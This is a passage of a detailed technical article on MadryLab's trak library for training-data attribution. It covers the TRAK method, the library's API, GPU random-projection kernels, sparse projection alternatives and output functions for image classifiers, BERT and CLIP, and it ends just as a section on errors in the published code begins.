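# The trak library: MadryLab's PyTorch package for training-data attribution

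## What the package computes, from training gradients to scores

trak is an open-source software package that traces a machine-learning model's output back to the data on which the model trained. A user starts from a trained model and a target example, the example whose output needs explaining, and wants to know which training examples raised that output and which lowered it. The package returns one number per training example. Researchers call this data attribution: assigning each training example a score for its contribution to a chosen model output. The scores also serve for prediction. In the README of MadryLab's *TRAK*, the maintainers give the case of someone who removes certain examples from the training set and asks what would happen to a particular prediction.

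The package comes from Aleksander Madry's research group at MIT and runs on PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method behind it. The first version of the paper dates from 24 March 2023, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published it later that year. The method is called TRAK and the package trak, but PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists the package as traker. The source archive listed on PyPI's *traker 0.3.2* page is 36.4 kB, and the maintainers say in trak's documentation that the codebase is under 1,000 lines.

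The direct way to measure a training example's contribution is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. For a set of 50,000 images, that means 50,000 more training runs. Some earlier methods took less computation, but Park and colleagues point out that the ones that worked well on deep networks still needed thousands of trained models. TRAK needs a handful of trained models, or even one, and some linear algebra.

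### A trained network as a regression

A neural network computes an output from an input using its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. The small image classifier in the package's tutorial has about 2.3 million of them. A checkpoint is a set of parameters saved during or at the end of training.

Attribution explains a single number, f(z; θ), where z is an example (such as an image with its label) and θ is the model's parameters. For an image classifier, trak uses the log-odds that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient of f has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which f changes as that parameter increases. Ordinary training uses only the combined gradient of a batch, so trak has to compute the gradient for each example, called a per-example gradient, itself.

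TRAK rests on an approximation. Close to the trained parameters θ*,

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*) · (θ − θ*),

which is linear in θ. The gradient now sits where an ordinary regression has its input features, so for small changes the deep network behaves like a logistic regression on gradients. Logistic regression has a known shortcut: one step of Newton's method estimates how an output moves when one training example drops out, with no retraining. Park and colleagues take that estimate, leave out two of its correction factors, and apply it to gradients that a random projection has first shortened from millions of entries to a few thousand.

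### The calls in order

The main class of the package, TRAKer, needs three things from the user: a PyTorch model, a task such as `image_classification`, which fixes f, and the size of the training set. On creation it makes a results folder and a small metadata file. A complete run then looks like this:

```python
tracer = TRAKer(model=net, task="image_classification", train_set_size=50_000)

for k, state in enumerate(states):            # one pass per checkpoint
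    tracer.load_checkpoint(state, model_id=k)
    for x, y in train_batches:
        tracer.featurize(batch=(x, y), num_samples=len(y))
tracer.finalize_features()

for k, state in enumerate(states):            # same checkpoints, same IDs
    tracer.start_scoring_checkpoint(exp_name="test", checkpoint=state,
                                    model_id=k, num_targets=10_000)
    for x, y in target_batches:
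        tracer.score(batch=(x, y), num_samples=len(y))
result = tracer.finalize_scores(exp_name="test")
```

`load_checkpoint` takes a set of parameters and an integer model ID. It copies the parameters into the model and switches the model to evaluation mode, but computes no gradients. It also creates a folder on disk named after the ID, with empty arrays for later results, and a JSON file that records whether the checkpoint has completed the later stages.

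Most of the computing time goes into `featurize`. For each example in a training batch, it computes the gradient of f, projects it down to 2,048 numbers by default, and divides the result by the square root of the number of parameters. PyTorch's function transforms let it process the whole batch at once. The trak source for gradients also includes a slower version that loops over the examples, for models that the transforms do not support. `featurize` then computes a weight for each example, called the output-to-loss gradient, which is how fast the training loss changes with f. For a classifier, the trak source for model outputs stores this as 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. `featurize` saves the projected gradients and weights to disk, along with a flag that marks each example as done.

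The projected gradients form a table Φ with one row for each of the n training examples and one column for each of the k projected dimensions. `finalize_features` loads this table, computes Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ and writes the result, which has the same shape as Φ, to a second file. It stops with an error if any training example is missing.

The second half of the run processes the target examples. `start_scoring_checkpoint` takes the same checkpoint and ID as before, an experiment name and the number of targets. It loads the parameters, records the experiment in a JSON file, and creates one array for the targets' gradients and another for the scores. `score` then takes a batch of targets. According to the trak source for TRAKer, it computes the gradient of f for each target, projects it in the same way as the training gradients and saves it, but does not compute the scores. If the user has skipped `finalize_features`,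 `score` logs an error and returns without saving anything.

The multiplication happens in `finalize_scores`, which needs only the experiment name. With M checkpoints, the scores of all n training examples for a target z are

τ(z) = [ (1/M) Σₘ Φₘ(ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹ φₘ(z) ] ∘ [ (1/M) Σₘ qₘ ],

where φₘ(z) is the target's projected gradient at checkpoint m, qₘ is the list of n training weights, and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. The code averages the weights separately and multiplies once at the end. It writes a table with one row per training example and one column per target, and returns the same table to the user. Sorting a column gives the training examples that did most to raise or lower that target's output.

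### A case with three training examples

Suppose the projection leaves two dimensions, the training rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the target is (1, 0). Then ΦᵀΦ is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Multiplying Φ by the inverse gives the features (2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 1/3). Their inner products with the target are 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3.

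Inner products of the gradients alone would have given scores of 1, 0 and 1. The inverse changes these to 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3 because it accounts for overlap among the training examples. The new scores are the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares that rebuild the target from the training rows: 2/3 (1, 0) − 1/3 (0, 1) + 1/3 (1, 1) = (1, 0). The row (1, 1) has a second component that the target lacks, and the negative coefficient on (0, 1) cancels it. So a training example can get a negative score even when its gradient is orthogonal to the target's.

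Including weights of, say, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 changes the scores to about 0.07, −0.17 and 0.17. The row (1, 0) matches the target perfectly but has the score closest to zero. Its weight of 0.1 means the model already gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, so the example has little effect on the parameters.

A positive score means that the training example raised the model's output for the target, so removing the example from the training set should lower that output. Removing the example with a score of −0.17 should raise it. For a classifier, the output is the log-odds of the label that the user passes in for the target. If that is the true label, examples with positive scores helped the model classify the target correctly. If it is the wrong label that the model chose, they helped cause the mistake.

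### Where the code departs from the paper

On the toy case, trak would return about 0.13, −0.33 and 0.33, twice the values above. After inverting ΦᵀΦ, the package divides the inverse by the mean absolute value of its entries, which is 1/2 here. This division is not part of the method. According to a comment in the code, it is there so that the numbers can be converted to float16, the 16-bit format that the package uses by default to save memory and that cannot hold very large or very small values.

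Because of this division, the size of a score has no absolute meaning. A score of 0.3 does not predict that the output will move by 0.3, and scores from two different models are not comparable in size. With a single checkpoint, the division changes neither the order nor the signs of the scores, because it uses the same positive constant for all of them. With several checkpoints, the ranking of training examples can change, because each checkpoint gets its own divisor before the code takes the average. Doubling all gradients at one checkpoint leaves that checkpoint's term in the paper's formula unchanged, because the inverse cancels the change, but it makes the term in the code four times as large. Checkpoints with larger gradients therefore count for more in trak than in the paper's plain average.

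The argument `lambda_reg` adds a constant to the diagonal of ΦᵀΦ before the inversion, as in ridge regression, which keeps the entries of the inverse from becoming very large when ΦᵀΦ is nearly singular. The default of 0 works when the training examples far outnumber the projected dimensions, as with 50,000 images and 2,048 dimensions. With 1,000 training examples and the default dimension, ΦᵀΦ has no inverse, and the user has to lower `proj_dim` or set `lambda_reg` above zero. A good value does not transfer easily between models because the package rescales the gradients before adding the constant.

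The package leaves out the last step of the paper's algorithm, soft-thresholding. This step reduces the absolute value of every score by a fixed amount and sets scores to zero if their absolute value was below that amount, on the assumption that most training examples have no real effect on a given output. `finalize_scores` saves the weighted averages without thresholding them. Anyone who wants sparse scores can add the step in a line or two, but has to choose a new threshold because the package's scores have an arbitrary scale.

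The paper's algorithm trains M separate models, each on a random fraction of the training set (possibly all of it). trak does no training and instead accepts whatever checkpoints the user supplies.

### Running it on CIFAR-10

TRAK's *Quickstart* applies the package to CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The model is a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, trained for 24 epochs (passes through the training data). The text refers to three models, but the script as printed trains only one and saves five checkpoints of it between epochs 12 and 23. The maintainers advise using several checkpoints and report that this improves the scores significantly.

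The tutorial's data loader randomly mirrors training images by default, and the tutorial leaves this setting on when it passes them to `featurize`. About half of the stored gradients therefore come from mirrored images, and the mirrored half differs at each checkpoint. Passing `augment=False`, as the tutorial does for the targets, gives gradients for the original images.

The package keeps its arrays in memory-mapped files, which a program can read and write piece by piece without loading the whole file. With default settings, and with all 10,000 test images as targets, the tutorial's run produces these files:

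| File | Contents | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grads.mmap` | projected training gradients Φ | 50,000 × 2,048 | 205 MB per checkpoint |
| `features.mmap` | Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ | 50,000 × 2,048 | 205 MB per checkpoint |
| `out_to_loss.mmap` | training weights | 50,000 × 1 | 0.1 MB per checkpoint |
| `_is_featurized.mmap` | progress flags | 50,000 × 1 | 0.2 MB per checkpoint |
| `{exp_name}_grads.mmap` | projected target gradients | 10,000 × 2,048 | 41 MB per checkpoint |
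| `scores/{exp_name}.mmap` | final scores | 50,000 × 10,000 | 1 GB in all |

Without the projection, the training gradients alone would take about 227 GB per checkpoint. Scoring needs only the features, so users can pass `del_grads=True` to `finalize_features` to delete `grads.mmap`, which halves the space used for training data. The maintainers recommend a projected dimension between 1,000 and 40,000. At 40,000, each of the two large arrays grows to 4 GB.

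The progress flags let the user resume an interrupted run. When the user reruns the same script, `load_checkpoint` finds the existing folder and reopens its files, and `featurize` skips every batch whose examples all have their flags set. The batches must be the same as before. If a batch mixes finished and unfinished examples, as can happen after a change of batch size, the code computes gradients for the whole batch but reserves rows only for the unfinished examples, and the run stops with an error.

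Checkpoints do not depend on one another until the final average, so a computing cluster can process them in parallel. The trak tutorial for SLURM, a widely used cluster job scheduler, submits ten jobs with one GPU each. Each job uses its job number as the model ID and runs all the calls up to `score` for one checkpoint. A short script then calls `finalize_scores` once. Each job has to pass its own ID to `finalize_features`. Otherwise the call tries to finalise every checkpoint in the shared folder, including those that other jobs have not finished.

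Parallel jobs also share the folder's JSON files. In TRAK's *API reference*, the maintainers warn that running several TRAKer objects at once with `load_from_save_dir` set to true can cause read and write problems. True is the default, and the SLURM recipe doesn't change it. But if it is set to false, the object ignores earlier work and `load_checkpoint` overwrites the arrays of a half-finished checkpoint with empty ones, so an interrupted job starts over.

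The maintainers warn most plainly about mismatched model IDs. If a user gives a checkpoint one ID while featurizing and another while scoring, the package gives no error message. `finalize_scores` then combines target gradients from one checkpoint with training features from another, and because all the arrays have the right shape, it returns a full table of meaningless scores. trak's storage code checks only that a folder with the given ID exists. The maintainers have asked for suggestions on how to fingerprint a model's parameters robustly, so that the package could detect the mismatch.

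The tutorial numbers its checkpoints in whatever order the file system lists them. This is safe within one session, but the order can change between sessions, for instance after the user adds a checkpoint. Writing the ID into the file name solves this, whereas sorting the file names does not help if the new name falls in the middle. A quick check for mismatched IDs is to score a training image as its own target, without mirroring at either stage. If the IDs match, the image cannot receive a negative score for itself, apart from rounding error, so several clearly negative self-scores are a sign that something is wrong.

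Two other mistakes also raise no error. With `num_samples`, `featurize` fills rows in the order the examples arrive, so a shuffled data loader attaches gradients to the wrong training examples. Users who shuffle must pass each example's index through `inds` instead. The metadata file records the projected dimension, the type of random matrix and the size of the training set, but not the random seed, so a user who featurizes with one `projector_seed` and scores in a later session with another compares vectors from two unrelated projections.

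## Random projection and the fast_jl CUDA kernels

`featurize` multiplies a gradient by a random matrix to shorten it to 2,048 numbers by default. TRAK could not run on large networks without this step. The random matrix is too large to store, so this step needs the most specialised code in the package.

BERT-base, one of the language models in *TRAK*, has about 108 million parameters. In half precision (two bytes per number), one gradient takes 216 MB, so the gradients of the 50,000 training examples in that experiment would fill 10.8 TB. Without projection, the package would also have to invert a ΦᵀΦ with 108 million rows and columns instead of 2,048.

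The random matrix has a row for every parameter and a column for every output dimension. For BERT-base, that makes about 221 billion entries, or 440 GB in half precision, which is too large for the 40 GB A100 GPUs that Park and colleagues used.

### What the projection preserves

The random matrix P has p rows and k columns of independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, and it projects a gradient g to φ = Pᵀg. The expected value of φᵢ · φⱼ is k times gᵢ · gⱼ, so the projection preserves inner products on average, up to the constant k. If two gradients are at right angles, the cosine between their projections typically differs from zero by about 1/√k, which is 0.03 for k = 1,000, 0.02 for 2,048 and 0.005 for 40,000. This error does not depend on the number of parameters. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) extends the guarantee to sets of vectors. If k is at least a constant times log(n)/ε²,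 all distances between n vectors stay within a factor of 1 ± ε with high probability.

Park and colleagues argue that inner products are enough for their purpose. If gradients stay roughly constant during training, how fast any output changes depends only on their inner products, so a model with projected gradients follows nearly the same path. In *GraSS*, Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) point out that the guarantee has a gap, because the scores also involve an inverse matrix, and the projected version of that matrix ignores whatever lies outside the subspace that P happens to select. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well a given k works.

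The entries of P can be drawn from a normal distribution (Gaussian) or be +1 or −1 with equal probability (Rademacher). Both preserve inner products on average, but Rademacher entries never give a larger error than Gaussian ones, and each needs only one random bit. The paper's algorithm uses Gaussian entries. According to trak's source for TRAKer, the package uses Rademacher entries on a GPU and Gaussian ones on a CPU, where PyTorch did not support drawing the ±1 values in half precision.

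### Choosing proj_dim

Researchers compare projection dimensions using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They train models on random subsets of the training set, then predict each model's output on a target example by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, so a score of 1 means a perfect ranking.

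On CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found that the LDS rises with the projected dimension k up to a point and then falls. Too few dimensions distort the inner products. Park and colleagues suggest that the LDS falls at larger k because the projection loses its regularizing effect. This is plausible because, if k equals the number of training examples, Φ is square and Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ is the identity matrix, so a training example used as a target gets all its credit from itself.

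Park and colleagues found that the best projection dimension increased as they averaged over more models, so a user with only a few checkpoints should probably start near the lower end of the maintainers' recommended range of 1,000 to 40,000. They used 4,000 for BERT-base, 15,000 for ImageNet and 20,000 for CIFAR-10.

### The projector classes

A projector in trak is an object whose `project` method takes a batch of gradients and a model ID. trak defines several projectors, and users can also write their own.

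`NoOpProjector` returns the gradients at full length. This can work for a model with fewer parameters than training examples, such as a small logistic regression.

`BasicSingleBlockProjector` creates the whole projection matrix and calls PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication. The maintainers added it for testing and warn that it runs out of memory on an A100 for most models.

`BasicProjector` creates 100 columns of the random projection matrix at a time, multiplies the gradients by them and overwrites them with the next 100. For BERT-base, each block takes about 22 GB and there are 21 blocks, all of which it generates again for every batch. With batches of 32, one pass over 50,000 examples writes about 700 TB of random numbers to GPU memory and reads them back. Users short of memory can construct a `BasicProjector` with a smaller `block_size` and pass it to TRAKer. A block of 10 columns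 takes 2.2 GB.

`CudaProjector` calls fast_jl, a separate package written in C++ and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. TRAKer uses `CudaProjector` by default whenever it can, and `ChunkedCudaProjector` for large models.

A seed determines every entry of the matrix, so the projectors can discard it and generate it again for the targets. `CudaProjector` adds 10,000 times the model ID to the user's `projector_seed`, which gives each checkpoint its own matrix. Averaging over checkpoints therefore also reduces the projection error.

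### How fast_jl avoids storing the matrix

`BasicProjector` is slow mainly because it writes every random number to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. The arithmetic itself is fast. Park and colleagues explain that their kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) generates each entry of P when it needs it and never writes it to main memory. The kernel sometimes generates the same entry more than once, which is faster than storing it. For a batch of 32 BERT-base gradients, the kernel has to read 6.9 GB of gradients, parts of them repeatedly, while `BasicProjector` also moves about 450 GB of random numbers.

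The kernel cuts each gradient into roughly 100 pieces, projects the pieces in parallel and adds up the results. Within a piece, each output number has its own thread. Threads that run together keep gradients and random entries in shared memory, a small, fast on-chip memory, so that each random entry can be reused for all the gradients in the batch. The multiplications run on Tensor Cores, the GPU's circuits for matrix products. Park and colleagues measured speed-ups of more than 200 times over the block-by-block method on their hardware.

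The number of multiplications stays the same, at p times k per gradient.

### Batch sizes and large models

fast_jl has separate functions for batches of 8, 16 and 32. `CudaProjector` picks the smallest one that fits the batch, up to the limit in `proj_max_batch_size`, which is 32 by default. In the API reference, the maintainers give maximum values of 32 for an A100, 16 for a V100 and 40 for an H100.

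V100 users have to lower the batch-size setting themselves, because TRAKer's startup test runs fast_jl only with the function for batches of 8, which a V100 can handle. If a later call needs more resources than the GPU has, the run stops with an error message that recommends a smaller value. Raising the setting to 40 on an H100 has no benefit, since the code never uses a function for batches larger than 32.

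The setting also determines when chunking starts. fast_jl requires the number of parameters times the batch size to stay below a fixed limit. A comment in the source code for trak's utilities gives this limit as the largest int32 value, but the code uses the largest uint32 value, about 4.29 billion, which is twice as high. BERT-base just fits at a batch size of 32, which allows 134 million parameters, but not at 40, which allows 107 million.

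Above the limit, `ChunkedCudaProjector` groups the model's weight tensors into chunks, projects each chunk with its own seed and adds the results. This is equivalent to one projection with a taller matrix. A model with a billion parameters needs at least eight chunks. The class copies each chunk into a buffer that takes up 8.6 GB in half precision. A smaller batch size doesn't shrink the buffer, because the chunks get larger to compensate.

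The code never splits a single tensor, so a model with one tensor above the limit, such as a very large embedding table, causes an error. So does a batch with more examples than `proj_max_batch_size`. Users who fine-tune only a small part of a large language model face a less obvious problem. They can list the relevant parameters in `grad_wrt`, but TRAKer still computes the chunk sizes from the whole model. The sizes then don't match the gradients, and an assertion in the projector fails. Passing in a `CudaProjector` built for the smaller gradient avoids this:

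```python
from trak.projectors import CudaProjector, ProjectionType

projector = CudaProjector(grad_dim=num_selected_params, proj_dim=2048,
                          seed=0, proj_type=ProjectionType.rademacher,
                          device="cuda", max_batch_size=32)
tracer = TRAKer(model=net, task=task, train_set_size=n,
                grad_wrt=selected_names, projector=projector)
```

### Installation and the silent fallback

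The command `pip install traker` compiles nothing and does not include fast_jl. Users who want fast_jl need `pip install traker[fast]`. The PyPI page *Fast random projections on GPU* lists fast_jl 0.1.3 only as source code, so pip has to compile it on the user's machine. The package supports Nvidia GPUs from the V100 onwards. According to TRAK's *Installation FAQs*, installation requires CUDA toolkit 10.0 or later and a matching version of the C++ compiler gcc, which is 7.5 to 10 for CUDA 11 and 7.5 or later for CUDA 12.

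TRAIS-Lab advises users of *dattri*, its library of attribution methods, to keep pip below version 23 and PyTorch below 2.3 because of known problems with fast_jl, which dattri uses for projections. PyTorch 2.3 came out in April 2024, so following this advice today means using an old version.

Precompiled files are also available from the PyPI page *Fast JL*, where a GitHub user called dwahdany offers them under the name fast-jl-binary for Python 3.9 to 3.13 on 64-bit Intel and AMD machines running Linux. An extension compiled for one PyTorch version often fails to load in another, and the file names do not include the PyTorch version. The Python 3.13 file must have been compiled for PyTorch 2.3 or later, because earlier versions do not run on Python 3.13.

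If fast_jl is missing or its trial call fails, TRAKer logs two error messages and continues with `BasicProjector`. The run still produces valid scores, but slowly. A nearly full GPU can also trigger the fallback. The run will then probably crash soon, because one block of `BasicProjector` takes 50 times as much memory as the trial gradient.

The official installation test does not catch a missing fast_jl. The maintainers recommend `trak.test_install(use_fast_jl=True)`, which creates a TRAKer, featurizes 20 random examples and reports that fast_jl works. But the test also turns off error messages. On a machine with a GPU and no fast_jl, TRAKer falls back to `BasicProjector` and the test still reports success. Running `import fast_jl` is more reliable, as is constructing a `CudaProjector` directly, which raises an error if the package is missing.

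`BasicProjector` and `CudaProjector` derive their seeds from different formulas and produce different matrices. If a user featurizes on a machine with fast_jl and later scores on one without it, the fallback therefore makes the scores meaningless, just as changing `projector_seed` would.

### Sparse projection as a replacement

dattri took over the projector along with its interface. In TRAIS-Lab's *Random Projection*, the documentation for dattri's `random_project`, the batch limits for each GPU are the same as in trak. TRAIS-Lab has since developed a faster method as part of the GraSS project and published its kernel on PyPI as sjlt.

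sjlt stands for sparse Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform. In fast_jl, every gradient entry contributes to all k outputs, whereas sjlt by default assigns each entry to one random output with a random sign. Take the gradient (3, −1, 2, 5) and two outputs. If the first and last entries go to output one with signs + and −, and the middle two go to output two with signs − and +, the result is (3 − 5, 1 + 2) = (−2, 3). The amount of computation in sjlt's default setting therefore doesn't grow with k, and zero entries can be skipped.

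Hu and colleagues tested this with TRAK on three models, using ten checkpoints, 5,000 training examples and an A40 GPU. They also tested GraSS, which keeps a random subset of the gradient's entries and applies the sparse projection to them. The table gives projection time and LDS.

| Model | k | Dense baseline | sjlt | GraSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network (0.11M parameters) | 2,048 | 0.90 s, 0.415 | 0.49 s, 0.417 | – |
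| | 8,192 | 2.44 s, 0.435 | 0.48 s, 0.436 | – |
| ResNet-9 (4.8M) | 2,048 | 31.5 s, 0.416 | 12.4 s, 0.413 | 0.37 s, 0.412 |
| | 8,192 | 81.9 s, 0.475 | 17.5 s, 0.475 | 0.40 s, 0.455 |
| Music Transformer (13.3M) | 2,048 | 100.8 s, 0.291 | 21.6 s, 0.306 | 2.7 s, 0.284 |
| | 8,192 | 269.9 s, 0.401 | 21.3 s, 0.386 | 2.7 s, 0.341 |

The baseline that Hu and colleagues call FJLT is probably fast_jl. They ran TRAK through dattri, which uses fast_jl. FJLT is a structured projection whose running time hardly depends on the projection dimension k, but the measured times grew with k as they would for a dense projection. On the Music Transformer, each additional 2,048 dimensions added 55 to 57 seconds.

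On the two image models, sjlt matches the baseline's accuracy and is much faster. On the Music Transformer with 8,192 dimensions, it is almost 13 times faster but slightly less accurate. GraSS is about 100 times faster there, but its LDS drops from 0.401 to 0.341. Hu and colleagues found that their kernel is faster than ordinary dense multiplication only when k is about 256 or more.

Speeding up projection speeds up the whole run by much less, because computing the gradients still takes time. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hu and colleagues compared a version of GraSS for linear layers with LoGra, an earlier method that projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately. With 4,096 dimensions per layer, GraSS's compression step processed 2.7 times as many tokens per second as LoGra's, but the full stage of computing and saving projected gradients was only 18% faster.

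Sparse projection has its own bottleneck on a GPU, because many threads try to add to the same output at once and have to take turns. *FlashSketch* (Dwaraknath, Kim and Pilanci, 2026) restricts where the nonzero entries of the matrix can fall, so that each group of threads has its own block of outputs. The group adds up its results in shared memory and writes them to main memory once. Like fast_jl, the FlashSketch kernel generates the random entries as it goes. In the GraSS pipeline on MNIST, it ran up to 3.2 times faster than TRAIS-Lab's kernel with no loss in LDS.

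trak has no built-in support for either sparse kernel, but a short custom projector can call sjlt. The parameters that TRAIS-Lab's *Sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform CUDA Kernel* lists do not include a seed, so the custom class should save the projection for each checkpoint and load it again to score the targets.

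## Model-output functions for image classifiers, BERT and CLIP

The `task` argument sets the model-output function f(z; θ). The library attributes this function's value to training examples, and the projector reduces the function's gradient to fewer dimensions. Users can pass the string `image_classification`, `text_classification` or `clip`, or write their own output function.

Each string stands for a subclass of `AbstractModelOutput`. Every subclass has two main methods. `get_output` computes the function f, and TRAKer takes its gradient. `get_out_to_loss_grad` computes the output-to-loss gradient, which weights each training example in the final score.

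PyTorch's function transforms run `get_output` on one example at a time, so it receives each tensor in the batch as a separate argument, without a batch dimension. `get_out_to_loss_grad` receives the whole batch and returns a column with one weight per example. For the built-in tasks, the maintainers derived the formulas for these weights by hand, so the code calculates them from the model's probabilities without a second gradient.

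The source has a fourth string, `iterative_image_classification`, which users have to combine with `IterativeGradientComputer`, the slower class that loops over the examples. According to trak's gradient source code, that class ignores `grad_wrt`, so it cannot limit the gradients to a few layers.

### Image classifiers

An image classifier gives every class a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits g into probabilities. The correct class y gets

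p = exp(g_y) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ).

trak attributes the log-odds of that class. The sum over all classes cancels, which leaves the correct logit minus the log-sum-exp of the others:

f = log(p / (1 − p)) = g_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(gⱼ).

The code computes the right-hand side, which stays accurate even when p is so close to 1 that 1 − p would round to zero.

Suppose the logits are 2, 0 and 1, and the first class is correct. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, so p = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. The output is f = 2 − log(3.72) = 0.69, and the weight is 1 − p = 0.335.

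Park and colleagues chose the log-odds, f, because they turn classification with any number of classes into a single yes-or-no problem. Using a separate problem for every pair of classes would mean a million problems for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The usual training loss, −log p, equals log(1 + exp(−f)), which is the logistic regression loss, so the shortcut for logistic regression still applies.

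trak's classification tutorial gives the derivative of the loss with respect to f as 1 − p, while the BERT tutorial gives it as −(1 − p). The BERT formula is mathematically correct, because the loss falls as f rises. But the code in both tutorials returns 1 − p as the weight, which is correct for the scores. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so training on an example raises its f, and raises it more when 1 − p is larger. With the positive weight, a positive score means that the training example raised the target's output.

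Users who write their own class can get this wrong. The maintainers suggest automatic differentiation when the weight is too hard to derive by hand, but for a classifier, differentiating the loss gives −(1 − p). Users have to negate this result before using it as the weight. Otherwise every score has the wrong sign, and the most helpful examples appear at the bottom of the ranking.

The weight considerably improves TRAK's predictions. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues measured an LDS (the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs) of 0.499 with the weight and 0.391 without it.

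### Why f is not the loss

The training loss also turns a model and an example into one number, so it could serve as f, but TRAK approximates f by a function that is linear in the parameters, and a classifier's loss is strongly nonlinear. In the example above, raising f by 1 lowers the loss by 0.24, and raising it by another 1 lowers the loss by only 0.10. Lowering f by 1 from the starting point raises the loss by 0.45.

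Park and colleagues describe the choice of f as a trade-off. If f covers too little of the model, the Newton step must account for all of the network's curvature, and if f is the loss, the linear approximation must account for too much. They also cite experiments and theory suggesting that the log-odds are close to a sum of separate contributions from the training examples, as adding up attribution scores assumes.

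Using the loss in place of f would also change ΦᵀΦ. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of f. TRAK puts only the gradient of f in Φ and applies the weight 1 − p separately. With the loss, each row of Φ would instead be multiplied by −(1 − p) for its example. An example with p = 0.99 would then contribute only a ten-thousandth as much to ΦᵀΦ, so the matrix would mostly reflect the examples that the model gets wrong.

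### BERT

The BERT tutorial uses QNLI, the task of classifying whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. With two classes, f and the weight are the same as for images, and only the inputs change. BERT takes three tensors: `input_ids` (the text as numbers), `token_type_ids` (which part is the question and which the sentence) and `attention_mask` (which positions are padding). trak needs each batch as a tuple of these three tensors and the labels, in that order. Hugging Face's data loaders return dictionaries, so the tutorial includes a short function to convert them.

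The maintainers also wrap the Hugging Face model. They explain that the wrapper lets them pass inputs by position, but the built-in `TextClassificationModelOutput` passes them by name. The wrapper is essential because it returns only the logits, whereas a Hugging Face model returns an object with several fields and the built-in class expects a plain tensor. The wrapper also adds a prefix to every parameter name, so users have to load a saved checkpoint into the inner model first and then give TRAKer the wrapper's parameters, as the maintainers do.

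The tutorial uses 5,000 training examples, ten targets and 1,024 projected dimensions, a much smaller setup than Park and colleagues used for their BERT results. They also removed the tanh function, which flattens large values, from before the classification layer. This raised the LDS, but the tutorial's wrapper keeps tanh.

The built-in class does not work directly with models such as DistilBERT, which take no `token_type_ids`. A wrapper can solve this by accepting and ignoring the argument, as long as the batch includes a dummy tensor in its place. Regression and tasks with several correct labels need a new output function.

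For text generation with a language model that fills in masked words, Park and colleagues add up the log-odds of the correct token at every masked position. trak has no built-in class for this. They tested it on mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, to find which training texts had taught it particular facts. The keyword search BM25 was better at finding texts that state the fact, with a ranking score of 0.77 against 0.42 for TRAK, where 1 is best. They then removed training texts for 50 facts and retrained the model. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34% when they removed TRAK's highest-ranked texts, 10% when they removed BM25's, and 12% when they removed the texts that state the facts. TRAK with the summed log-odds therefore seems to find texts the model learned from, even when those texts do not contain the fact.

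A summed output, however, has no exact weight, because f alone does not determine the loss. For example, two masked tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give f = 0 and a total loss of 2.41, while two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 give the same f but a total loss of 1.39. Averaging 1 − p over the tokens is a reasonable substitute, and trak's CLIP class does something similar.

### CLIP

CLIP learns from images with captions. It turns each image and each caption into a vector, called an embedding, and the inner product S_ij measures how well image i matches caption j. For each pair in a batch, training raises S_ii relative to the similarities with other pairs. This amounts to two classification problems, picking the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. trak adds their log-odds:

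f = −log Σⱼ exp(S_ij − S_ii) − log Σⱼ exp(S_ji − S_ii).

The code computes the formula above, but the CLIP tutorial has a different one, with exp(−S_ii) − exp(−S_ij) inside the sums. When the model matches a pair better than all the alternatives, these differences are all negative and the logarithm is undefined.

For true log-odds, j should run only over the other pairs. Park and colleagues' published formula also includes j = i, which turns each of the two terms into log p and makes f the negative of the loss.

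The output for one pair depends on other pairs, but `get_output` receives only one at a time. The user therefore calls `get_embeddings` before featurizing. By default, `get_embeddings` computes and stores embeddings for up to 50,000 pairs, and `get_output` then draws 300 of them at random as a simulated batch. The draw can include the pair being evaluated, which is rare with 50,000 stored pairs but common in the tutorial, which stores only 600.

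The class keeps one set of embeddings, so users with several checkpoints have to call `get_embeddings` again after loading each one, both when featurizing and when scoring. It also treats stored embeddings as constants, so the gradient of f accounts for the parameters' effect on the pair's own embeddings but not on the other 300.

`get_output` also simplifies by leaving out the temperature, a learned factor by which CLIP multiplies the similarities before the softmax. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and of 0.2 and 0 to two others. Without the temperature, the weight of the two wrong captions in the gradient is split 55% to 45%. With a factor of 100, the closer one gets practically all of it. So unlike CLIP's training, trak gives hard and easy alternatives almost equal weight.

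Park and colleagues still got good results with this kind of output. They trained CLIP models on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs, then removed the 400 training pairs with the highest scores for a given target and retrained. The similarity between the target image and its caption fell by 0.36, where 1 is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all similarities. Removing the target's 400 nearest neighbors in CLIP's embedding space instead lowered it by 0.11.

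### Errors in the published code

The released CLIP class probably cannot reproduce those results. The problems below were identified by reading the source of version 0.3.2 without running it, and searches found no matching GitHub issues.

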